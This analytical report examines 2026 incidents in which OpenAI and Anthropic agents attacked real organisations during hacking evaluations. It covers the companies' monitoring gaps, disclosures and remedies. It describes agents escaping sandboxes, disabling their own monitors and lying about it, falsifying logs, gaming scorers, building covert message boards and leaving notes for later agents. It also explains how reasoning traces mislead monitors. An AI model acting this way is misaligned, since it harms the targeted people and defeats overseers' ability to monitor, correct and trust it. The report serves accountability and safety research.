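OpenAI has confirmed part of the claim. It had two relevant kinds of monitoring. Its cybersecurity tool, which watches networks and accounts, raised the alerts in June and July. Its chain-of-thought monitoring uses automated monitors to examine an agent's reasoning traces and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get past safeguards. OpenAI said it had historically concentrated chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work, with less attention to research work, which includes evaluations. It also said the version of this monitoring in place by late August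 would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had "been running" in July.

This implies that no comparable system was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the attack. OpenAI did not say whether evaluations ran on a separate system, whether the lack of monitoring was a default setting or a choice for these tests, or why it had allowed this.

Even if the newer monitor had paged the security team "more than a day" earlier, as OpenAI claims, the agents might already have been online. They regained internet access on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. OpenAI also made its estimate after it knew the course of the attack. A page might not have stopped the agents either, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

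The second claim is more serious and less clear. In July, one of Reuters' sources said that earlier tests of the models had "yielded cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected". It is unclear from this sentence who disconnected them. The forum post on the agents' notes says that models had probably cut off their own monitors, but allows in a footnote that developers might have disabled them, perhaps by accident. If a model did it, it defeated one of the company's main safeguards, whereas a mistake by staff would reveal little about the models. Reuters could not establish whether the disconnections were linked to the Hugging Face attack.

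An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them, so it is unclear whether the disconnected monitoring was one of them. The signers asked OpenAI to describe each such case. According to Casar's follow-up letter of 2 September, no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied them".

OpenAI's report does bear on whether the models evaded monitoring in the Hugging Face incident itself. The company found that models had sometimes tried to alter or erase the records of their own work. It said that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw, and that the models had mostly targeted the automated graders, with little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. The signers cannot tell from these findings whether anything, or anyone, had switched off a monitor in an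 earlier test.

### Why the Claude incidents went unseen for three months

Anthropic also had records, but it had no alert when its three incidents happened. It found them later by reviewing stored transcripts of 141,006 runs. The incidents involved six of those runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company spent the spring strengthening its security and monitoring its own internal agents. According to the post, this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

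Sampling is a poor way to catch something as rare as six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic did not give the size of its samples, but if it had checked a random tenth of all runs with software that recognised every incident in them, it would still have missed all six about 53 per cent of the time. Reviewing every transcript works much better, but unless the review happens while the agent is running, it finds incidents only after the damage is done.

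By 24 July, when Anthropic identified the incidents, the oldest had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days, depending on which day in April it occurred. In his follow-up letter to the company, Casar called this "roughly three months" and wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic's August admission about sampling supports Casar's reading. Anthropic had called the search a "proactive review", which is true in the sense that neither of the victims it had reached had complained.

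Question 3 is about when Anthropic could have halted the incidents, but Anthropic described no moment at which a person halted any of the six runs. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. The internal research model stopped by itself, and Opus 4.7 did not stop any of its four runs on recognising that the target was real. The attacks were already over when Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July.

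Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped, which amounts to a "no" to question 5, about whether it had verified Irregular's environment. It added that somebody could have watched the evaluation logs live, and that both firms could have read transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Checking the network logs would have been simplest, because a machine meant to be offline should produce no traffic to outside addresses, and one connection would have been enough to show the mistake.

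It is still unclear who was responsible for monitoring. Anthropic said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this does not show how the two firms had divided the work in April. On 2 September, Casar repeated the signers' question about Irregular's monitoring in more precise terms. He asked whether anyone at either firm had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July, whether the firms had kept network logs, and who had been responsible for reading them.

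In its August comment to Reuters, Irregular discussed only the cause of the fault, not why its monitoring missed models attacking real companies. Anthropic had said in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. The signers asked Anthropic about Irregular, which meant the answer could cover Anthropic's own part in the arrangement but could not speak for Irregular's staff.

OpenAI did not discover its incident at Irregular by itself either. Irregular told OpenAI about it two days after Anthropic had told Irregular about the Claude incidents. OpenAI probably learned of this attack because it had disclosed another one by its models, which led Anthropic to search its records and Irregular to check its other clients' tests.

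### What the companies changed

AISI staff shut down the British tests within about an hour of noticing the activity. They too were late, since the runs had begun three days earlier, but once an alert reached someone, AISI finished the shutdown in about a fifth of the time OpenAI had needed on 19 July.

OpenAI's main change is to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to eventually monitor all work in which a model has access to tools. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a shorter post published the same day as the report, OpenAI said it would put significantly more computing power into this monitoring.

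OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot then confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they evidently wanted a reason to stop it. On 19 July, the two half-hours together would have led to a pause by about 13:03 UTC, well before the agents had read OpenAI's stored secrets. But only alerts that the system grades as severe lead to a page, and OpenAI did not say whether a port sweep during a hacking test, like the one in June, would qualify. Staff who get many false alarms from such tests may also become quick to dismiss alerts.

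For now, people still decide whether to stop an evaluation. OpenAI is working on a system that would end one if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its reply to Casar and Matsui, also described a more ambitious goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Neither capability existed when OpenAI replied.

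OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause an evaluation and which behaviour staff must report to their superiors. These are perhaps the most relevant items in its plan. Better monitors would have helped in the days after 8 July, but in May and June people had seen the behaviour, and OpenAI had no rule requiring them to act on it. For tests by outside firms, OpenAI had already promised on 4 August to work on monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

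On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work, according to AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app, so it may have mistaken the alerts for forbidden messages. On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

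OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. It said it had no satisfying explanation and could not yet tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. These cases do not answer the signers' question about the earlier tests, which took place before July. They do show that the question was reasonable, because a 30-minute rule cannot help if the agent has turned off the monitoring system that starts the 30-minute count.

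For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for a model probing its test environment aggressively, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic investigates only after the agent has stopped, whereas under OpenAI's rule, someone has up to half an hour to understand an alert before the agent has to stop. With Anthropic's approach, false alarms will end some valid tests.

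The classifier would not by itself have prevented the incidents at Irregular, which happened in an outside firm's environment. Anthropic relies on rules for outside firms. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to keep the tests offline by default and to verify this before each evaluation. It also asked them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to end the exercise when it goes out of bounds. Anthropic has resumed outside evaluations on these terms. It did not explain in the August post how it would check compliance, which was the weak point in April.

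Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, but models had taken advantage of various configuration mistakes. None of these cases compromised outside systems. The mistake at Irregular was thus the same kind as Anthropic's own, but more harmful.

Anthropic's software flagged some tasks in its training programme as faulty, for instance because a model could cheat on them, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. The company said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. As with the decision at OpenAI on 27 June, the failure came after the alert, so more monitoring would not have fixed it.

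## Why the agents attacked and what their written reasoning can prove

Several questions in the letters bear on why the agents attacked other organisations. The signers asked both companies what objectives and instructions the agents had, how the tests scored them, and what their reasoning traces show (OpenAI question 12, Anthropic question 9). They also asked both about the models' training and tools (OpenAI question 14, Anthropic question 11). They asked only Anthropic how Mythos 5 had tried to get money (question 15) and what evidence the company had, apart from the models' own writing, for treating its incidents as mainly operational failures (question 16).

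Question 16 has mattered most. Anthropic withdrew much of the claim behind it within a month of the letter.

### How a scored test can reward an attack

The program that scores a capture-the-flag exercise may check only whether the agent's answer matches the correct flag. An agent that got the flag another way would then receive the same score as one that broke into the assigned machine. Even if the instructions forbid other methods, such a program cannot enforce that rule.

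Scores also shape a model during training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. That includes cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In an experiment described on 31 August, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could score by cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Anthropic later tested a model trained to cheat in a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, and it attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models attacked.

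This makes reward hacking a plausible cause of the real attack. But the experiment used another company's model in a setup designed to make break-ins easy, so it cannot show how OpenAI's agents acquired their behaviour.

Impossible tasks add to the temptation to cheat. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be exploited through the flaw the agent is instructed to use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

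One of Anthropic's incidents began similarly, when the internal research model's target shut down automatically partway through the exercise and the model searched for it on the internet. Anthropic later re-ran the episode with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time when the re-run started from the moment it found its target gone, but within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time when the re-run started later, as it was reasoning about whether the internet was real. Whatever one concludes about the model, the testers made a mistake by giving a persistent agent an unsolvable task and no clear way to stop.

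The reduced safeguards explain why the agents met so few obstacles, but not why they attacked. Of the main models involved, Anthropic says none of its three was a "helpful-only" version, and Wijk and colleagues say the same of OpenAI's two.

Anthropic has since run its filters on the records of its first three incidents. The filters that ship with its public models would have blocked each run within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), stopping the test as well as the attack. The filters probably reacted to the instructions, which describe a hacking exercise.

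A second filter, which evaluates each action of Anthropic's coding agent before it takes effect, gives a better idea of what ordinary safeguards would have done. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. Anthropic had assured Casar in August that its production safeguards would have prevented all three incidents, but its figures support that claim only for the first filter.

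### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts with complete reasoning traces.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board took part.

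About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the research prototype, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This largely answers the signers' question about which models took part, although the investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI redacted some of the investigators' account of how it trained and used the prototype, which question 14 partly covers.

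OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer. The agents had soon worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped to find other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked.

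As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. Stricter scoring may therefore not fix the problem, since these agents went to Hugging Face because they expected a strict scorer.

A short summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) also lists less common reasons that agents gave in their traces. Some wrote that they were seeking solutions to particular tasks, and others that they were seeking credentials or computing infrastructure that the group could share. OpenAI's original explanation was therefore incomplete but not false.

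Question 12 is easiest to answer on the agents' instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. The agents discussed this rule at length. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined the attack anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

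Wanting a high score does not fully explain this. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Many had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but they were still helping other agents at some risk to themselves. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they helped. The investigators did not look into this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

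The investigation covered only the period OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the prototype, so they could not test any explanation by changing the situation and watching what the model did. They depended on data that OpenAI collected for them, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

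The records were also incomplete and partly falsified. The investigators estimate that they had just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own commands, in what looked like small tests. This falsification is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the logs its graders and monitors saw were unaltered, unless OpenAI meant only that the logs were not changed after they were written.

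The investigators' greatest difficulty was the volume of text, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. They had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

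The counts of agents and messages are the firmest part of the report, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. The finding on motive is weaker because it depends on the reasons the agents wrote down, which were selected and summarised largely by another copy of a participating model. Those written reasons are still the best evidence available, and they fit what the agents did. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell once they found little there about the scorer.

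### Anthropic's claim that the models believed in a simulation

On 30 July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to what the models had believed. It had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Hacking exercises also often contain realistic details, so the models mistook real companies for part of the simulation, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's words, and pursued only the goal they had been given.

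The argument that the models' values were sound and the people who set up the test were at fault requires both that the models held this belief and that the evidence in front of them justified it. In July, Anthropic was relying on the reasoning traces to show that the models held the belief, and its own account already raised doubts about whether the evidence justified it.

Opus 4.7 never fitted the explanation well, since it had carried on after recognising that the company was real.

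Mythos 5 was a harder case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity) and partly because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

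In his follow-up letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) quoted the company's admission in this passage that the model had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". He objected that a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion" was exactly what question 16 had asked Anthropic to rule out. This is slightly unfair, because Mythos 5 had correctly concluded only that publishing would be an attack if the internet was real. But Anthropic's reply had described follow-up experiments without giving their results, and Casar was right that the traces could not settle the matter without those results.

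Casar also complained that Anthropic had not explained how Mythos 5 tried to get money. Anthropic gave more detail a week later, on 9 September. The model had tried to use credentials for online payment processors and had searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It reached a real checkout page run by the payment company Stripe, described the page as simulated, and entered a standard test card number. It also found a cryptocurrency wallet but did not control its key.

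All the attempts failed, and a test card would not have worked on a live page anyway. Anthropic's description does not identify the owners of the payment credentials or explain how close the other attempts came to succeeding, which was the second half of question 15. The episode is also relevant to question 16, because a model that was sure the checkout was real would have had little reason to try a test card. This is some evidence that the model's talk of a simulation was sincere.

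### What a reasoning trace leaves open

When a model writes that it is in a simulation, it may have reached that conclusion through a fair reading of the evidence or through a selective one that favored finishing the task. The statement may also be an excuse that does not match what the model has registered internally. The words would be the same in all three cases, and only the first would support what Anthropic said in July.

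The signers cited a good source for their doubts: research by Anthropic's own staff. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 per cent of the time.

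Those were older models answering short questions, and an agent on a task lasting many hours probably has to write down more of its thinking. The percentages therefore do not apply to the 2026 incidents, but the general finding that a trace can leave out something that changed the model's behaviour still applies.

Anthropic's September assessment used several methods to address this problem. One was re-runs, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original record, changed a detail, and checked whether it still attacked. If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that it wasn't should have stopped the attack.

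| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Carried on at about the same rate |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of re-runs if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
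| Internal research model | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of re-runs |
| Internal research model | Inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real | Stopped every time |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against the target in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Acted against the target in 23% of re-runs, mostly just reading |

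The first result for Mythos 5 is the most damaging to Anthropic's July account. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of re-runs without the added signs and about 88 per cent with them, but its behaviour hardly changed. In one re-run it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". The model did stop using that route when the evidence left no room for doubt, so its beliefs made some difference.

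The internal research model had been Anthropic's most encouraging case, because it recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might be behaving better. The 5.5 per cent figure suggests that the model stopped partly by luck. However, the re-runs covered only the next ten actions, so the model might have stopped later in many of the others.

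For Opus 4.7, the important question was whether it had permission to attack. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time. It answered yes 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that it had none.

Anthropic also tested beliefs more directly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in only 1 per cent of its actions. It was therefore capable of recognising the evidence, but something about the task interfered.

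In another test, the researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it had committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88 per cent of answers. The figure was close to zero by the time the package went online, although the evidence was no weaker. The model also admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

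These answers are still the model's own statements, and Anthropic found that they changed with the wording of the question. They are useful when compared with each other, because an honest and stable belief seems unlikely to depend so much on who would read the answer.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs, could in principle remove the need for self-reports. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. The Stripe page was among those 44, which counts against the innocent explanation for the test card. But the tool's translations can contain made-up details, and Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own.

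A reasoning trace can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic used one of its after-the-fact monitors to review the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Both companies are extending their monitoring of reasoning, but this result suggests that they should not rely on it alone.

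### The British test as a check on Anthropic's explanation

In the British tests, by comparison, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 still attacked real people in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In August, the institute's researchers were unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI (2026) published its analysis on 23 October, the same day that Anthropic published its assessment of the case.

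*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's full results. The researchers examined the attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Long-running agents periodically write a summary of their work and continue from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked the model separately about the situation.

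After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every re-run. When the researchers then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and behaviour in just three of the models.

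The institute called this "motivated reasoning". In one case, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had merely been confused, some of their mistakes should have supported the opposite view.

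The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its output usually identified, correctly, that its tools were returning fabricated results.

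Anthropic and the institute shared findings as they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent. The institute also had to account for its own test. But it had full access to the transcripts and ran its own experiments. It found the same bias in a case where the connection was intentional.

### How much of the operational explanation survives

Anthropic changed its position in stages. On 31 August it described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September it came close to fully conceding the point in question 16, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

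The operational failure was still real. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline, and nothing in the later evidence contradicts that. The re-runs suggest that clearer instructions about scope would have helped, at least for a few turns. But the false information in the prompt is not enough to explain the models' behaviour, because Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as real, and Mythos 5 kept going when shown strong evidence that the internet was real.

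Anthropic now describes the incidents at Irregular as serious, but as more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign that the models in those incidents had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they were doing. In the British test, however, Mythos 5 invented people to deceive the maintainer, though apparently still to complete its exercise.

Anthropic has not found out why Mythos 5 reasons this way. Mild forms of the same bias appeared in 3.4 per cent of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late in it, so the training does not seem to have rewarded the bias directly. The company's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

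Newer Claude models do better, but it is unclear by how much. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In the institute's exercises, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1 per cent of runs. Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it also counted lesser acts, such as faking an identity, and because its test software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the newer models more often recognise alignment tests and may behave well for that reason.

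METR could provide a more independent view. Anthropic signed an agreement giving it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and the British institute is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. This work is separate from METR's 20 October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could veto the review's publication. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight", and they did not have the access to information that Anthropic described in a later announcement on independent evaluators.

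## Whether a model left instructions for later models

In question 15, which went only to OpenAI, the signers asked whether any model had acted to undermine the company's ability to "control, align, or oversee" either "future models or future instances of itself". Their examples were instructions, notes, code and other artifacts left in OpenAI's infrastructure for later instances to find. These can outlast the agent that left them, so stopping the agent does not necessarily end the problem. The signers asked OpenAI to describe every case it knew of, including what the model had left, where, and how the company had responded.

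The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* paraphrased the question as whether a model had left anything to help future instances escape OpenAI's constraints. The letter's wording is broader. It covers models that OpenAI had yet to train, and actions other than leaving notes, such as altering a program that tests those models. But it applies only to actions "intended" to undermine control, so OpenAI could argue that it excludes a case where an agent told others how to get around a restriction to help them pass a test.

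### What Reuters reported

The signers based the question on a July Reuters story. Three people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that an agent left notes in a part of OpenAI's infrastructure, "apparently for future versions of itself", explaining how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. This claim is better supported than the one about disconnected monitoring, which came from only one source. Reuters did not quote the notes, name the model or say whether any other agent had read them, and it could not link them to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI complained of inaccuracies in the story without specifying them, and its response neither confirmed nor denied that the notes existed.

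The phrase "future versions of itself" is ambiguous. NDTV's *AI Left Notes For Its Future Self To Escape Human Constraints* rendered it as "successors" and then discussed AI systems that build more powerful ones. The forum post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out less alarming possibilities. Agents on long tasks routinely save notes for their own use, so the "future version" could be the same agent an hour later or a helper on the same task. Notes for agents on unrelated tasks would be more worrying, but the post treats this explanation as less likely because an agent that habitually records its progress would leave notes wherever it was working, even outside its sandbox.

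That guess was reasonable in July, but OpenAI's later disclosures weakened it. The message board in Artifactory began on 12 May with a request for a missing file. OpenAI has published a line of the agent's reasoning, "Could communicate by uploading note", which shows that the agent meant others to read it. By 26 May, agents were relying partly on information from the board to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, the first clear case of agents sharing a specific technique for this was on 26 June. Those posts resemble the notes Reuters' sources described and may well be the same ones, but OpenAI does not link them in its report.

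### Notes that pass from one agent to another

An agent's note can weaken human control while that agent is still running only if other agents find it, act on it, and get past some restriction as a result. They have to do this before the operators notice, because stopping the runs ends the exchange. The July attack, in which about 1,200 agents used the board, meets all these conditions.

Wijk and colleagues describe how the agent that started the July board handed its work to a second agent, which arrived about ten hours later with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent the second a file of findings, and the second went on to direct hundreds of others. The second agent succeeded the first only in taking over its job, since both were running at the same time.

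A note meant for a later run has to survive the end of the first run and any clean-up, and the later agent needs access to the same storage and a reason to trust the note. If operators stop every agent but leave the storage intact, a later agent could still find and use it. In July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier group's method of signing messages to prove who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this group, which fell outside their agreed dates.

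The most serious case of this kind occurred on 19 July and involved two different models. In a separate test, agents running on another internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used it to create a new administrator credential and regain control of the program. Axios reported that the model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release. OpenAI does not say whether the earlier agents had left the material for others or had just not removed it. That difference matters for question 15, although it did not change the effect on the security of OpenAI's systems.

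Claude models had done something similar. According to the law firm Steptoe, AISI's incident report describes how separate runs, mostly of Mythos 5, turned a public GitHub repository into a "message board" for instructions and artifacts that later agents used. The report was public before the letters were sent, so the signers could have asked Anthropic a version of question 15 as well.

### What a new model could learn from an old one

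Passing a note to a model that does not exist yet is harder. The note would have to enter the new model's training data or training code. It would then have to get past the developer's filters and change the model's behaviour in a way that testing missed. If all that happened, deleting the original note would not undo the change. No public evidence shows that an agent's instructions have reached a new model in this way.

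OpenAI's report describes a related effect that required no instructions. When the company rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, it erased the messages on the old board. Two days later, agents built a new board by a different method. OpenAI says that these agents had been in training while the first board was available. Training had also reinforced improvised cooperation between agents by rewarding it. In one training run that contributed to the research prototype, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious exchanges, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

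So the model itself probably kept the tendency to build message boards after the clean-up. This does not fit question 15 well, because no agent had to intend it. It is arguably a worse problem than the one the signers described, since OpenAI can erase a note much more easily than a learned habit.

The behavior may also have spread to other models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using "derivative models", so it had already made other models from the prototype. Its report does not explain how the company made them or whether they behaved the same way. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether the prototype had generated training data for other models, because that was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's planned changes include stronger filtering of synthetic data (training material produced by models) and alignment tests for models used as "teachers" for others.

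### The systems used to build and test future models

The signers asked OpenAI in question 13b which systems, if compromised by its internally deployed models, could let those models influence the training, evaluation or safety testing of a future model. Question 10b to Anthropic covers the same subject. An agent that alters a scoring program or a store of training data can do more damage than one that tampers with a single test, because it can affect every model that later depends on that program or data. It might also disable the tests that would have revealed the damage. Outsiders need to know which systems have this kind of influence to judge how serious a break-in was.

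OpenAI's report partly answers this question, though not explicitly. Agents more than once gained administrator control of Artifactory, which served the environment where OpenAI trained and evaluated models. From 9 July, an agent planted altered software in Artifactory under the name of a trusted test component. Any test that later loaded the component would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no sign that this had happened, and concluded that the agent was trying to complete its own task. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the platform that builds and checks software for the same environment.

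Those agents were being tested, but the signers asked about models doing the company's own work, which may have access to such systems by design. For instance, the coding agent that removed its monitor in October was working on OpenAI's software at a programmer's request. Anthropic's statement that its evaluations had no access to sensitive internal systems doesn't cover the Claude agents its staff use. As with the logs, both companies had a fair reason not to publish a full list, because it would show attackers which systems to target.

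### Undermining oversight or passing a test

Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI's agents were sharing ways to pass tests. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations made up 22 per cent of all 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for surveillance footage of the theft, hoping to replace it. In this comparison, the agents were trying to deceive whoever marked the test, but not to gain wider control.

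Besides leaving reminders for themselves, the agents helped agents working on other tasks, sometimes doing worse on their own as a result. The forum post had described this as the more worrying possibility. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which taught models that working with other agents is worthwhile. The post had suggested a similar cause in July, and warned that developers might have little control over whose scores a model ends up trying to raise.

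An agent can use a note to get past a restriction whatever motive the note's author had, but the motive matters for predicting what the models will do next. Agents that leave notes only to pass tests should mostly stop once their tasks are solvable and the scoring is sound, while agents trying to weaken oversight would have reason to continue.

Reading the notes together with the reasoning that led to them would be one way to tell the difference. Advice on hiding from human staff or avoiding shutdown would be hard to explain as help with a test, particularly if it was addressed to agents on unrelated tasks. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' plans to falsify records were aimed at the automated scorer. But they examined only one transcript from before 6 July, and the notes Reuters described in July date from before the attack.

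Researchers could get stronger evidence by giving the prototype solvable tasks and seeing whether it still left notes that did not help its own score. OpenAI has denied even its own researchers access to the deactivated prototype. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents the most informative test while it lasts.

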